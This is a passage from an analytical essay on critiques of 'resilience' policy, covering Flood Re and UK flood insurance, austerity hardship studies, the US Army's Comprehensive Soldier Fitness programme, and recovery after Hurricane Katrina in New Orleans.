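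If a family's home has a 6 per cent chance of flooding each year and their insurance premium ignores the risk, fitting a flood door makes the country better off but leaves them poorer, because much of the saving goes to whoever would have paid the claim. An official would be wrong to call them irresponsible for refusing. Asking them to pay would shift a cost onto them, as critics describe, and it would be fairer for the insurer or the state to buy the door. Defra has moved some way towards this. Under the old rules, property-level schemes could get central money only in places at the highest risk, and needed proportionally high contributions from elsewhere. They now compete for funding on the same terms as embankments.

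In a telephone survey of 1,131 people for the official report on resistance and resilience, many people in areas of significant flood risk recognised the benefits of property-level measures, including long-term savings. *Homeowners perceptions of property level flood risk adaption*, a survey of households that flooded in 2007, found wide agreement that the measures could reduce worry and strain within families. Respondents were much less sure that insurers would lower their premiums in return.

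People may want the measures but be unable to afford them. The flood researcher Rotimi Joseph and colleagues estimated what households would pay to avoid the stress and worry of flooding, and found only a weak correlation with income. This suggests that poorer people value a dry home about as much as richer people do, but it doesn't show that they have the cash. Tenants may also need their landlord's permission to change the door.

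### Flood Re

The simplest version of the burden-shifting charge doesn't fit UK flood insurance well. The government and the insurance industry set up Flood Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), under the Water Act 2014. A household at high risk buys an ordinary policy, and its insurer can pass the flood part to Flood Re for a fixed premium. That premium depends on the home's council tax band, a rough guide to its value, rather than its flood risk. The premiums don't cover Flood Re's expected claims and costs, so a levy on all UK household insurers makes up the difference.

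The subsidy is large, at roughly £450 a policy. According to Flood Re's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026), the levy raises £160m a year and the scheme covers about 353,000 policies. Before the scheme began, the average home insurance quote for a household that had made a flood claim was about £4,400. By March 2026 it was about £1,316, some 70 per cent lower. Every eligible property that Flood Re sampled during the year could get at least five quotes. Insurers presumably recover the levy from their customers, so households at low risk of flooding help to pay for the insurance of those at high risk.

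This shifts a cost away from exposed households, in the same years that officials were telling them to take more responsibility. But the shift isn't always progressive. According to Flood Re's *FAQs*, from October 2025 the company charged insurers £192 for a combined buildings and contents policy in band A and £1,613 in band H, the top band in England. Even so, Rudgard (2026) reported in *Flood Re to Cut Insurance Payouts to Richest UK Households* that the scheme was unfairly favouring wealthier households and faced reform to reduce multimillion-pound payouts. In late November, Rudgard's (2026) *Luxury Home Insurance Payouts Under Threat From UK Flood Reforms* described an insurer that had spent tens of thousands of pounds housing one wealthy client after a flood. Flood Re has also halved premiums for low-income homes, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Flood Re halves premiums for low-income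 homes, prepares for 2039 exit*.

The subsidy is due to end in 2039, and by then Flood Re must manage a transition to premiums that reflect each home's risk. The company believes that if it left the market today, many of the households it supports would face significant increases in premiums, if they could get cover at all. In English flood policy, this planned transition most clearly supports the charge that costs are being shifted onto households, although it has not been completed yet.

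Flood Re is preparing householders for the change. Its Build Back Better scheme lets them add up to £10,000 of protective measures when they repair a home after a flood, so it helps only those who have already been flooded. The company is also developing certificates that would rate a home's resilience so that insurers could take it into account. *Flood Re prepares for 2039 exit with resilience platform* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company wants to turn its BeFloodReady programme into a national platform for property-level resilience. In the annual report, the chair at the time, Bridget Rosewell, wrote that households that receive support should be "enabled, and expected" to reduce their own risk. Her successor, Simon Green, has called for a shift from recovery towards preparedness (Hughes, 2026, *Flood Re chair urges shift from flood risk to resilience*).

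A decent argument for the transition is that cheap premiums that ignore risk are part of why the family with a 6 per cent chance of flooding has no financial motive to fit the door. Premiums that reflected risk would create that motive, but they would charge everyone for the risk, including people who can't afford the door or whose landlord won't fit one. Whether 2039 turns out like the invented district depends on how far defences and household measures reduce the risk before the subsidy ends, and on who pays for those measures.

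### Grit on a low income

Austerity offers stronger evidence that costs moved. *Gritty Citizens* (Donoghue and Edmiston, 2020) draws on 41 interviews from two studies of financial hardship, conducted between 2013 and 2016 in East London, Leeds, Pembrokeshire and Cornwall. Everyone in one study was unemployed, lived in a deprived area and had an income below the relative poverty line. Participants in the other described themselves as suffering hardship, and many had jobs. The interviewers asked about money, daily life and dealings with the benefits system, but not directly about resilience as a policy.

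Donoghue and Edmiston used speeches and policy documents to identify three changes, especially after 2010. Ministers had first presented hardship as a temporary sacrifice, but people were increasingly expected to cope with it indefinitely. Government departments paid for training in "mental toughness" for young people at risk of being out of work and education. Ministers also defended benefit cuts and stricter conditions for receiving benefits as ways to encourage personal responsibility and financial resilience.

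In the interviews, Liam said that job centre staff could suspend his money for months after an argument, and that he depended on family and friends for food. Madeline, who was too ill to work and facing eviction, was challenging a decision to end her sickness benefit and had sold almost all her furniture. Dave was giving money to his struggling daughter while choosing between food and heating. Where relatives and friends were also poor, households lent each other money depending on who had been paid and whose bills were due.

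Donoghue and Edmiston concluded that the policy undermined itself. People need to have some security already, such as savings or a dependable income, to absorb a shock, and the government was withdrawing that security in the name of resilience. They also found that people had less control over their lives. Barry described looking for work as a full-time job, and lost four weeks' benefit after he apparently missed one entry when the system moved from paper to computer.

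In official language, reliance on the state was a personal failing, but many interviewees blamed benefit rules and public services for their difficulties. Some argued with staff, appealed, or left the system altogether.

These interviews show how a cut or sanction can pass a cost from the state to a claimant, and then to the claimant's mother. They can't show how often this happened, because neither study recruited a representative sample, and Donoghue and Edmiston had no matching interviews from before 2010. Mykhnenko's doubt about whether resilience causes such policies applies here too. Donoghue and Edmiston themselves trace the demand for "active citizenship" to the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010, which combined it with more generous support for people they thought deserving.

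### What counts as coping?

A family may look resilient because someone else is bearing some of the burden. *Resilience, Hardship and Social Conditions* (Dagdeviren, Donoghue and Promberger, 2015), a conceptual article that reviews existing research, describes this problem. It credits the idea of resilience with treating poor people as resourceful rather than as passive victims. But a person who holds several jobs to pay the rent may be losing health, sleep and time with children, and a loan from a friend transfers some of the risk to the friend. A study that records only whether the rent was paid will miss these effects.

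Dagdeviren and colleagues also warn that researchers may mistake a family's circumstances for its character. In one study in Massachusetts, the most resilient families were those that knew how to get outside help. Resilience also does not look much like a fixed trait, since an American study found that half the people who escaped poverty fell back into it within five years. Officials who describe people as good at coping also have an excuse to cut support further.

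The article describes a form of resilience that doesn't shift costs onto households. Researchers who studied County Tyrone, Newhaven and Oldham after the 2008 crisis found that the welfare system had offset some of the recession's effects. Dagdeviren and colleagues call this protection "socialised resilience". It works on much the same principle as Flood Re, which spreads losses among people whose homes haven't flooded.

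Dagdeviren and Donoghue (2019), in *Resilience, Agency and Coping with Hardship*, looked at how households had responded to hardship. The project's researchers interviewed households in nine countries, including Britain, in 2015, starting with 24 in each. Dagdeviren and Donoghue divided the responses into three kinds. In the first, households absorbed the shock in ways that left them worse off, such as eating less. In the second, they made longer-term adaptations, such as borrowing for basic needs or taking poor jobs under pressure. The third kind, transformative responses, left people better off and less vulnerable in the long term. Most responses were of the first two kinds, which Dagdeviren and Donoghue call "burden-bearing".

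That finding undercuts ministers' promise that resilience would lift people out of poverty. It is weaker evidence that British resilience policy created the burden, because the countries studied ranged from Finland to Turkey and had very different welfare systems. People with little money tend to cope by going without, whether or not their government calls that resilience.

### When does local responsibility bring control?

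Defenders of local responsibility can reasonably reply that residents know things a ministry in London doesn't, such as which drain blocks and which neighbour can't climb the stairs. Begg (2017), in *Power, Responsibility and Justice*, a thesis on flood management in England and Germany, notes that the growing range of measures has made involving local people seem necessary. Planning controls and emergency plans need local cooperation in a way that a sea wall doesn't.

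When the Somerset Levels flooded in early 2014, residents had not gained power to go with their responsibility, though they were not left with the blame either. Policy@Manchester (2014), a university policy blog, argued that the crisis put risk back in the hands of central government, despite the talk of empowering communities. David Cameron chaired emergency meetings and toured flooded villages, while local authorities lacked expertise in drainage. Politicians spent much of their effort blaming one another.

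*The floods our centralised system of government is to blame* (2014), an opinion article on the Labour-supporting site LabourList, argued that if authorities in Somerset had held both the power and the money for flood prevention, people with a real stake could have debated the choices. It conceded that the floods might have happened anyway. In June 2026 Hardy announced something closer to this arrangement, giving Somerset council £50m for local flood resilience and putting it in charge of delivery with local partners.

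Giving residents more influence can also lead to demands for collective protection rather than self-help. Harries and Penning-Rowsell found that decentralisation and public consultation made flood managers more responsive to the people at risk, and that this strengthened the case for engineered defences. The area they studied was prosperous, though, and people elsewhere may find it harder to make officials listen.

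The reply therefore holds when local people get money and authority along with the duty, and when they can carry out the task. Regional flood committees have some real power, because they approve the Environment Agency's yearly programme and can raise a local levy. A parish can keep its own ditches clear, but it can't control how much water arrives from upstream. People also need to be able to refuse. The residents' group in the river town can hand the siren back to the council if the money stops, but Barry couldn't refuse the new computer system without risking his benefit.

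## Does training people to be resilient make harm seem normal?

Many of the people Donoghue and Edmiston interviewed had learned to live on very little, but they still blamed the benefit rules for their hardship. Some critics of resilience fear that people will instead cope and stop blaming anyone. They worry less about the burden on households than about people being taught that disasters are normal, that nobody can stop them, and that the sensible response is to work on themselves. This is the normalisation charge, and its main advocates are political theorists.

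### The resilient subject

*Resisting resilience* (Neocleous, 2013) begins with a letter to a newspaper advice column from a 24-year-old woman whose boyfriend bullies her and who can't afford the fees for ending their lease. She thinks the practicalities might be less daunting if she could only learn resilience. Neocleous compares her letter with a list of resilience tips that appeared a month later in a US Army publication. The tips include eating broccoli, having dinner as a family and, under "Emotional", "Grab the challenge, not the way out of the challenge".

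Neocleous thinks the letter and the tips belong together. States now plan for the worst case, such as a terrorist attack or a financial crash, and expect citizens to imagine it too and prepare to recover. The future people imagine then includes disaster and recovery, but not a different kind of society. He calls this the state's attempt to colonise the political imagination, and concludes that "resilience is by definition against resistance". His best example is from April 2012, when British fuel tanker drivers were threatening to strike and Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said the country had to build resilience into the system to get through this strike and any other.

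Evans and Reid (2014) make the case at greater length in *Resilient Life*. They argue that modern states used to promise security, but liberal governments have dropped that promise and now ask people to accept exposure to danger as a condition of living well. They think this borrowing from ecology degrades politics, because people who accept exposure can no longer demand that their governments protect them. In an earlier article, *Dangerously exposed* (2013), they describe the "resilient subject" this produces as someone who must constantly adjust to the world and can't conceive of changing it.

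Reid put the argument more plainly in an interview, Haug's *Julian Reid on the Rise of Resilience*. He accepted that it is good to learn from bad experiences. But he objected to the assumption that whatever happens to you is your own responsibility, so that anger at anyone else becomes a sign of poor health. Reid considers anger the most fundamental political emotion.

In *Survival Subjects*, an article in the journal *Die Erde*, the geographer Lucas Pohl (2026) draws on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek to describe resilience as an ideological fantasy. Pohl argues that governments and aid agencies know what climate change will do but act as though societies could withstand it, so the fantasy lies in how they act rather than in a false belief. In his account, the resilient person is an ideal that people measure themselves against and never live up to.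 They sustain this ideal partly by contrasting themselves with people they imagine as less resilient, such as climate refugees.

Together these writers suggest an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Officials who promote resilience tell people that disasters will keep coming and that nobody can prevent them all.
2. They teach people to respond by changing their own outlook and habits.
3. People who receive this teaching come to see the harm as a fact of life.
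4. People who see a harm as a fact of life put less pressure on anyone to act on its source.
5. Someone could act on the source, and it is wrong to discourage people from demanding that.

Therefore, resilience programmes do wrong by making avoidable harm seem normal.

This argument is empirical except for the judgement that discouraging people is wrong. The critics can cite strategies and training manuals to show what officials teach, but they offer little evidence of what people then believe or whether those people demand less. Experiments on support for prevention come closer to testing these effects than any policy document does.

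The documents that critics cite don't always support them. Evans and Reid quote a 2012 report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "resistance" as the ability to avoid significant adverse effects, and they complain that this isn't a political claim. But the report uses the word as an engineer would, to describe what a sea wall does to water. It also recommends reducing people's exposure. It admits that nobody can eliminate risk completely, but that doesn't mean giving up on security.

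Evans and Reid's own remedy also poses a problem for their argument. Mitchell (2014), in a mostly admiring review, notes that they want a politics that welcomes catastrophe, and that they ask how anyone can imagine different worlds without coming to terms with the extinction of this one. They mean something more affirmative than mere survival, but a reader worried about people getting used to disaster might find this remedy more troubling than an evacuation drill.

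### Can a definition settle it?

If Neocleous's definition is right, nobody needs to study how trained people behave. But suppose a tenant in the river town takes a flood course, keeps a bag packed, and then joins a sit-in at the council offices to demand an embankment. Either she counts as resilient and the definition is wrong, or she doesn't and the critique no longer applies to the course she took.

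Neocleous's letter-writer raises the same difficulty. She seems to want resilience so that she can leave her boyfriend, since the lease, the notice period and the loss of her job daunt her. Neocleous could fairly answer that a cheap way out of the lease would help her more, but she isn't asking how to put up with her boyfriend.

David Chandler objected for a different reason. In *Pre-emptive strike*, an exchange with Neocleous, he suggested that Neocleous had concentrated too much on security policy, where disaster has always been a central theme. Chandler thought the real problem might be that resilience programmes promise transformation by building up the capabilities of individuals and communities. If he is right, many programmes teach people that change is possible but starts with the individual, which may be as convenient for a government as teaching them that nothing can change.

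Pohl's version is harder to test. Pohl concedes that the resilient subject doesn't exist empirically, and argues that the politics of resilience affects people without making them resilient. A survey that found no change in people's demands would therefore not count against the theory. But Pohl, following Žižek, locates the illusion in what people do rather than what they believe, and researchers can study what institutions do, such as whether agencies that adopt resilience targets then spend less on prevention. Pohl's article is conceptual and doesn't attempt this, but it cites the geographer Ben Anderson's complaint that critics who equate resilience with neoliberalism always treat its consequences as known in advance.

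### Comprehensive Soldier Fitness

The US Army programme that Neocleous mentions is a useful test, because the Army collected data on it. Comprehensive Soldier Fitness began in 2009, when suicide and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were increasing among soldiers who had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Steenkamp, Nash and Litz, 2013), a critical review of the programme, put its cost at $125 million and its reach at more than a million soldiers. *Does Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Work?* (Eidelson and Soldz, 2012) reported that about $31 million went, without competitive bidding, to the psychologist Martin Seligman's centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

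Every year, soldiers had to complete the Global Assessment Tool, an online questionnaire about their emotional, social, family and spiritual fitness. Those with low scores could take online modules. *Master Resilience Training in the U.S. Army*, by course designers Reivich, Seligman and McBride, describes the ten-day course where sergeants learned resilience skills and how to teach them to their soldiers. The programme drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change how they think and act. Its model was a civilian course that researchers had tested mainly for preventing depression in children and students, and never for PTSD.

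The Army's stated aims support part of the critics' argument. It wanted more soldiers to complete combat tours without illness, and more to "derive meaning and personal growth from their combat experience". The second aim is close to what Evans and Reid describe, in which officials present danger as good for people. The programme's developers also feared that constant talk of PTSD might cause more cases, and Steenkamp and colleagues thought the training materials deliberately played the disorder down. The Army called all this prevention, although the training was meant to change soldiers and did not address combat, the source of the harm.

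In December 2011 the Army published *The Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Program Evaluation. Report #3*, which compared questionnaire scores from more than 22,000 soldiers in eight brigades over 15 months. Four of the brigades had specially trained sergeants. The researchers said there was "sound scientific evidence" that the programme improved soldiers' resilience and psychological health, and the Army's news service reported that the training was working well.

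Steenkamp and colleagues looked at the size of the effects, which the evaluation reported as partial eta-squared, roughly the share of the variation in scores that the training accounts for. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.002, and for 12 of the 19 outcomes the figure was 0.000. The evaluators had already argued that effects across a whole population are usually small, and a tiny shift among a million people can indeed prevent many cases of an illness. But Steenkamp and colleagues could not see how one of the reported gains, a 0.71 per cent rise in "good coping", would stop anyone from developing PTSD, which the questionnaire didn't measure. According to a footnote, the online modules had no impact.

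Eidelson and Soldz doubted that even the small differences came from the training. Steenkamp and colleagues describe the brigades as randomly selected, but Eidelson and Soldz pointed out that researchers chose which units would get a trainer. Half the trained soldiers deployed during the study, while the untrained ones mostly stayed at home, so deployment could account for the differences. Eidelson and Soldz also warned that a soldier who breaks down after taking the course may feel more ashamed and be slower to seek help. This is a measurable version of Reid's worry about blame, but the evaluation didn't measure it.

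None of this shows that the programme changed what soldiers thought about war or its causes. The questionnaire covered things like flexible thinking, trust and friendship, so its scores can't show whether those views changed. In 2013 the Army's evaluators turned to diagnoses of mental illness and substance abuse, which measure health better but don't measure soldiers' politics.

The weak results make the normalisation charge less plausible here. If the training barely changed how well soldiers said they coped, which was its purpose, it probably didn't change their view of the war much either. Soldiers are also an odd group to test the charge on, because most of them presumably accepted war as part of the job when they joined the army, before they had the training.

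The programme may have had more influence on the people in charge. Eidelson and Soldz list a concern that it distracted from long, repeated deployments and heavy exposure to combat. Eidelson, Pilisuk and Soldz had earlier asked, in *The Dark Side of Comprehensive Soldier Fitness* (2011), whether non-military ways of resolving conflicts would do more for soldiers' well-being. A general who can point to a resilience programme may feel less pressure to shorten tours, whatever the soldiers think of it. To find out, researchers would have to study deployment decisions rather than questionnaire scores. The programme lasted despite the criticism, and CNA's *Examining Army Prevention Programs of Record* (2023) still listed it.

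### Adaptive preferences

Even if a survey had found that trained soldiers were calmer about war, the reason would still be unclear, because a person can become calm by wanting less or by managing distress better.

An adaptive preference is a want that someone has lowered to fit bad conditions. The philosopher Jon Elster explained it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen warned that if deprived people learn to want little, a government that measures only their satisfaction will conclude that they need little. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began to ease. Widows in the survey complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were generally more deprived.

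Suppose two tenants in the river town both sleep soundly when it rains. One has moved her valuables upstairs and signs every petition for an embankment. The other says that floods never bothered her and she wouldn't want to live anywhere drier. They would get the same score on a questionnaire about distress. The difference might appear if the council offered each of them a flat on higher ground at the same rent, but even a refusal would need careful interpretation, since the second tenant may simply like her neighbours.

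Stoic philosophy, which people often take for training in putting up with things, makes a similar distinction. *Getting out of the mess of life* (Carrigan, 2014) gives the example of a Stoic in an abusive relationship, who should see her situation clearly, stop railing against the fact that it exists, and then probably leave. That sort of resilience could help Neocleous's letter-writer.

People can also cope with harm and still object to it publicly. Pohl describes how journalists and policymakers kept asking survivors about their resilience after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Tracie Washington, president of the Louisiana Justice Institute, responded with a campaign called "Stop calling me resilient".

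The critics' argument doesn't depend on adaptive preferences. Diprose (2014), in *Resilience is futile*, argues that resilience encourages people to treat collective struggles as tests of personal character and to postpone radical demands indefinitely. A third tenant might want the embankment as much as ever but decide to protect her own front door first, and never get round to the petition. The council would hear as little from her as from a tenant who had come to want the embankment less. Such postponement seems a more likely effect of a short training course than a change in what people want, and it would be easier to detect, because researchers can count petitions and attendance at meetings.

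### Jamaica and Palestine

The geographer Kevin Grove studied how people in Jamaica used the national disaster agency's programmes, which tried to build resilience through community participation. In *Hidden transcripts of resilience* (2013), he drew on the anthropologist James Scott's idea of a hidden transcript, meaning what people with little power say and do out of sight of those with more. Grove found that people used the programmes for their own ends. They could take part without accepting the official view of why they were vulnerable or what they should do about it.

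The theorists lack this kind of evidence, and it counts against the assumption that people believe what a programme teaches them. If someone attends a workshop for the contacts and equipment, her attendance is weak evidence of her politics. But people can use a programme for their own ends without challenging the source of the harm. A community that gets the agency to clear a drain has benefited, but its housing may be as flimsy as before. Grove is not wholly optimistic, since he thinks, like Walker and Cooper, that government can absorb criticism. *Resilience as the policing of critique* cites his remark that critique can turn from the "saboteur" of government into its "motor".

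In *Resilience, resistance, infrapolitics and enmeshment* (2018), Philippe Bourbeau and Caitlin Ryan rejected the idea that people must be either resilient or resistant, and argued that the two processes can help each other. Their case was the Palestinian national movement. Palestinians use the word *sumud*, or steadfastness, for staying on their land and keeping ordinary life going under occupation. People who do this cope with terrible conditions while refusing to accept them. A movement whose members couldn't cope would have trouble lasting long enough to resist.

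Frauts (2017) had already raised a similar objection in a review of *Resilient Life*. Frauts pointed out that Black and Indigenous people have used resilience both to survive oppressive regimes and to resist them, and thought that Evans and Reid left the people they wrote about with little agency.

These examples refute the claim that resilience is by definition opposed to resistance, but they are weaker evidence against the same claim about official training. No ministry taught Palestinians *sumud*, and they already had a political movement that told them who was responsible for their situation. The Army's course taught soldiers to manage their thoughts and, judging by its published aims, did not explain who was responsible for their situation. So the political effect of learning to cope may depend on whether people also learn, from the course or elsewhere, who could address the source of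 the harm.

A study of trained and untrained residents could test this by adding a third group, whose flood course includes a session on who decides whether the town has an embankment. If attendance at planning meetings fell only among residents whose course lacked that session, the critics would have a good case against how officials teach resilience, but not against resilience itself.

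## Does resilience restore unjust arrangements after a disaster?

Some critics charge that resilience policy preserves the status quo. Officials who promise recovery need a picture of the recovered town, and the easiest one to use is the town as it was, with the same people owning the houses. Critics think this makes the poorest residents more likely to come out of a flood worse off than their neighbours, even if the town keeps demanding flood defences and blaming whoever failed to build them. They often cite New Orleans, most of which flooded when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

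### Making places resilient

In *From Resilience to Resourcefulness*, the geographers MacKinnon and Derickson (2012) make the general case against how both governments and activists have applied resilience to places.

They argue that an ecological concept becomes conservative when people apply it to social relations. An ecologist can ask whether a lake keeps working without asking who owns the fish. Officials who ask the same question about the river town will probably conclude that it works when the shops are open, the buses run and tenants pay their rent. The short leases on the low ground help the town work in this sense, so a plan to keep it going would leave them unchanged.

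Accepting Holling's concept doesn't mean accepting that plan, but officials can't use the concept to decide which features of a town are worth keeping. If nobody raises the question, the existing features tend to stay, and the people who benefit from them have little reason to raise it. The objection is stronger as a warning about this default than as a claim about the concept.

MacKinnon and Derickson also object that state agencies and experts define resilience from outside. A consultant might rate the river town on its sirens, household savings and number of volunteers, even though the tenants would have asked for five-year leases. Even if the consultant's advice is good, the residents have not chosen the aim.

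Their remaining objection is about scale. They think a place is made resilient or fragile mainly by processes at the level of capitalism as a whole, so looking for the remedy in the place itself is a mistake. The river town can't stop its largest employer from moving production abroad, or make mortgages cheaper. The objection is convincing about jobs and credit but less so about floods, because a council can stop builders from putting houses on the low ground.

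If outsiders shouldn't set the goals, residents need more control over their town, but that control won't give them much power over what hurts them if the causes lie far away. MacKinnon and Derickson offer community groups a different aim, which they call resourcefulness. In New Orleans, residents won an argument with outside experts, but this did little for most of the poor residents.

### Who benefits from a resilient system?

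An official who asks which features of a town to keep will run into disagreement. In *Resilience and Justice*, Fainstein (2014) argues that planners use the language of resilient systems to avoid this disagreement.

One of Fainstein's examples is a chart from the 2013 World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of political and business leaders at Davos. It maps the world's risks as a web in which everything is connected. The chart doesn't identify anyone as the cause of these risks, so a reader can't tell whom to regulate or tax. Fainstein remarks that this view of crisis won't trouble the leaders at the meeting.

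Planners can do something similar on a smaller scale. If a coastal city turns built-up land into marsh to absorb storm surges, the city as a whole may be safer, but some people will lose their homes. The word "resilience" doesn't specify who they are or where they will go. Risk assessments likewise estimate the chance of a flood without addressing whose risk it is or how much of it is tolerable. Residents of well-off suburbs can also defend a ban on dense housing as a way to keep green space that absorbs rainwater, even though their lawns and golf courses are bad for the water table.

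Fainstein thinks talk of recovery favours property owners because people treat whatever exists, or whatever owners want, as normal. When Amsterdam was reducing its social housing, its director of planning told her that the city was finally becoming "a normal city".

The disaster researcher Kathleen Tierney (2015), in *Resilience and the Neoliberal Project*, explains why people accept such a vague term. She calls resilience a boundary object, an idea loose enough that people from different fields can work together without first agreeing on what it means. An engineering firm, a church and an aid agency can all sign up to a resilience plan. Tierney cites a warning from the ecological researchers Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax that such terms can hide conflicts, because people believe they have agreed when they haven't.

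These problems are not unique to resilience. Fainstein and Tierney both compare it with sustainability. Fainstein also traces the idea of a city that nobody governs to a 1958 article by the political scientist Norton Long, published fifteen years before Holling's paper. A planner who uses a system model can still count who would lose their homes. So Fainstein has identified a bad habit among planners that the language of resilience makes easier to continue.

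She isn't satisfied with the Marxist alternative either. Marxists are willing to say who is to blame for a crisis, but in her view they offer planners little to do short of revolution. She wants planners to start by asking what would improve the lives of the most vulnerable people, and to say openly who stands to gain and lose from each decision.

### The green dots

After the hurricane, planners in New Orleans did show who stood to lose, and the response was furious. They produced what became known as the "green dot" map, which marked certain poor parts of the city as suitable for a return to open space. The idea was to make room for water instead of trying to keep it out everywhere, an approach the Dutch pioneered.

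This made some sense as flood policy, because empty land can flood without much harm to anyone. But poor people often live on the most exposed land because they had few choices, so the map put the cost of moving on those least able to afford it. Fainstein notes that where richer people have moved to the waterfront for the view, governments have largely tried to protect them and keep them there.

Officials withdrew the plan and let any neighbourhood rebuild if its former residents could find the will and the money. Poor neighbourhoods gained little from this defeat of the outside experts. According to Fainstein, a few had enough organisation and political support to rebuild, but most never recovered. People with resources got their city back much as it had been, while many without money or connections couldn't return. She concludes that "participation without financial resources is an empty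 promise", and that participation and market forces together favoured the well-off as much as the map would have.

Officials also used the hurricane as a reason to demolish public housing, which left poor residents with fewer options than before. This doesn't fit the usual idea of resilience as bouncing back, because the tenants' homes were part of the status quo and nobody restored them.

Something similar happened in the schools. Tierney describes how the authorities fired school employees, eliminated teachers' unions and turned nearly all the city's schools into charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Supporters say results have improved. Tierney replies that any improvement could be due to the federal money and charitable donations that arrived at the same time.

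New Orleans therefore suggests that people who had money and influence before a disaster tend to keep them afterwards, even while the institutions around them change a great deal. Because of those changes, it is poor evidence that recovery restores old institutions.

### What is a flooded house worth?

Aid rules can preserve earlier advantages. New Orleans received a lot of federal money, but Fainstein reports that officials, like private insurers, assessed property by its exchange value (what a house would sell for). They could have assessed it by its use value (what the house is worth to the people who live in it).

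Suppose, with simplified rules and invented figures, that a recovery programme pays for repairs up to the value of the house before the storm. Two houses of the same size each need the same $150,000 of repairs. The first is in a district where such houses sold for $200,000, so its owner gets the full $150,000. The second is in a district where they sold for $80,000, so its owner gets $80,000 and is $70,000 short.

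Wherever houses sell for less in poor or Black neighbourhoods, residents there will get less money for the same damage, even though income and race aren't part of the rule. The programme has spent $230,000 on repairs that cost $300,000, and under the rule the owner of the cheaper house has to find all of the missing $70,000. If officials had divided the same budget in proportion to repair costs, each owner would have received $115,000 and been $35,000 short.

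One argument for the cap is that spending $150,000 to repair a house that would sell for $80,000 looks wasteful if the owner could buy a similar house elsewhere for $80,000. Fainstein answers that compensation for lost property wouldn't pay for a decent home somewhere safer and wouldn't replace the neighbours. Her answer is especially convincing after a flood that has also wrecked many of the other cheap houses. Tenants who lost their public housing owned no property, so allocating the money by repair costs wouldn't have helped them either.

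### A recovery run by contractors

Road Home, Louisiana's programme to help people rebuild, was also notorious for leaving many applicants without help. The state hired a consulting firm, ICF International, to run it. By 2010, only 55 per cent of nearly 230,000 applicant households had received any assistance, according to figures that Tierney takes from the anthropologist Vincanne Adams. The other 100,000 or so had been unable to qualify or had given up.

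Applicants had to provide extensive documents to prove that they qualified, and the programme's staff photographed and fingerprinted them to prevent fraud. Adams argues that survivors had to become entrepreneurs and "empowered consumers" to get help. According to Tierney, persistence and willingness to take on more debt came to count as signs that a person deserved aid. Both presumably come more easily to people with savings and time off work.

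Tierney sees Road Home as part of a wholesale privatisation of the recovery. The federal government gave billions of dollars to companies such as Bechtel and Fluor without competitive bidding. The sociologist Kevin Gotham found that the contracts were so numerous and complicated that FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had hired one contractor to award contracts to others. Tierney lists cost overruns, corruption and profiteering among the results. The government also suspended for two months the law requiring contractors to pay prevailing wages on federal work.

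The Road Home figures show that the programme failed a great many applicants, but not that contracting out was the reason. Some households might not have qualified under any rules, and a state agency with the same rules might have turned away just as many. The figures also aren't broken down by income, so we can't tell from them whether the people who missed out were the poorest. The no-bid contracts and the overruns are better evidence against privatisation.

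Tierney goes too far in concluding that vigorous state action was impossible in an era when government could help people only through for-profit companies. Officials had choices about whom to help and how. The authorities were strong enough to tear down housing, fire school staff and suspend a wage law. Only a few years earlier, the federal government had compensated the families of people killed in the World Trade Center. Fainstein says the sums depended on the victims' earnings, but that even low-paid workers' families received fairly generous amounts.

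### "Stop calling me resilient"

Tracie Washington, the civil rights lawyer behind the slogan "Stop calling me resilient", told Al Jazeera that when people call her resilient, "that means you can do something else to me", as quoted in Black Agenda Report. A photograph in the art magazine Esse shows one of her organisation's flyers in New Orleans in 2015, ten years after Hurricane Katrina.

Washington objected to what other people conclude when they admire survivors. Dagdeviren and colleagues similarly warn that praise for coping gives officials an excuse to cut support, which can harm even people who have never attended a resilience course.

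The word can do damage in this way even if no policy document contains it. Researchers could test this by describing the same flood victims to two groups, calling them resilient to only one, and asking each group how much help the victims should get. The result is hard to predict because some donors may prefer to help people they expect to recover. Washington was speaking from experience, so her remarks are good evidence of how the praise sounded to her but weaker evidence of how it affected budgets.

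The organiser Ashley Shelton made a similar protest in *Stop Asking Us to Be Resilient* when Hurricane Ida hit Louisiana in 2021. She attributed the suffering of marginalised people to political will and rejected fate as an excuse.

### Scoring the strategies of 31 cities

New Orleans later joined 100 Resilient Cities, a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation launched in 2013. The foundation paid for a chief resilience officer in each city for a limited time but did not fund supporting staff. It also recruited "platform partners" to give cities tools. Tierney pointed out that most of these were engineering, technology and consulting companies, such as Microsoft, the data firm Palantir and ICF, which had run Road Home. The nonprofit and university partners were mainly American, although the member cities were around the world.

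Fainstein doubted the programme's premise. The foundation said in its call for proposals that many leaders lacked the expertise or money to build resilience in a way that met poor people's needs. She thought those needs went unmet because poor people lack political power, which a resilience officer can do little about.

Fitzgibbons and Mitchell (2019) had found little evidence testing the claim that resilience neglects equity, justice and power, so in *Just urban futures?* they analysed strategies from 31 cities, including Amman, Dakar, Mexico City and Rotterdam.

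*Analytical framework and data for evaluating a City Resilience Strategy's emphasis* (2019), a companion paper, explains the study's method. The study covers every strategy available in English by September 2018, except for most of the American ones, because including them all might have biased the results towards rich countries. The only American cities it includes are Dallas, Norfolk and San Francisco, so it doesn't cover New Orleans's strategy.

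Fitzgibbons and Mitchell drew up 36 criteria from research on justice and planning. They used eight to guide their notes and the other 28 to score the strategies. For each of the 28, a strategy got one point for dealing with the issue thoroughly, half a point for a partial or superficial mention, and nothing for ignoring it. A second reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, scored all the strategies separately, and the two readers' scores were about 97 per cent similar. They then discussed every strategy where their totals differed by more than 10 per cent and changed the scores of ten, which raised the similarity to about 99 per cent.

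In *Building inclusive resilience*, a thesis that combines this analysis with a case study of Toronto, Fitzgibbons (2019) concluded that resilience planning is "not inherently at odds" with social equity and justice. But planners who want both have to pay close attention to redistribution, recognition and participation when they carry out a strategy as well as when they write it.

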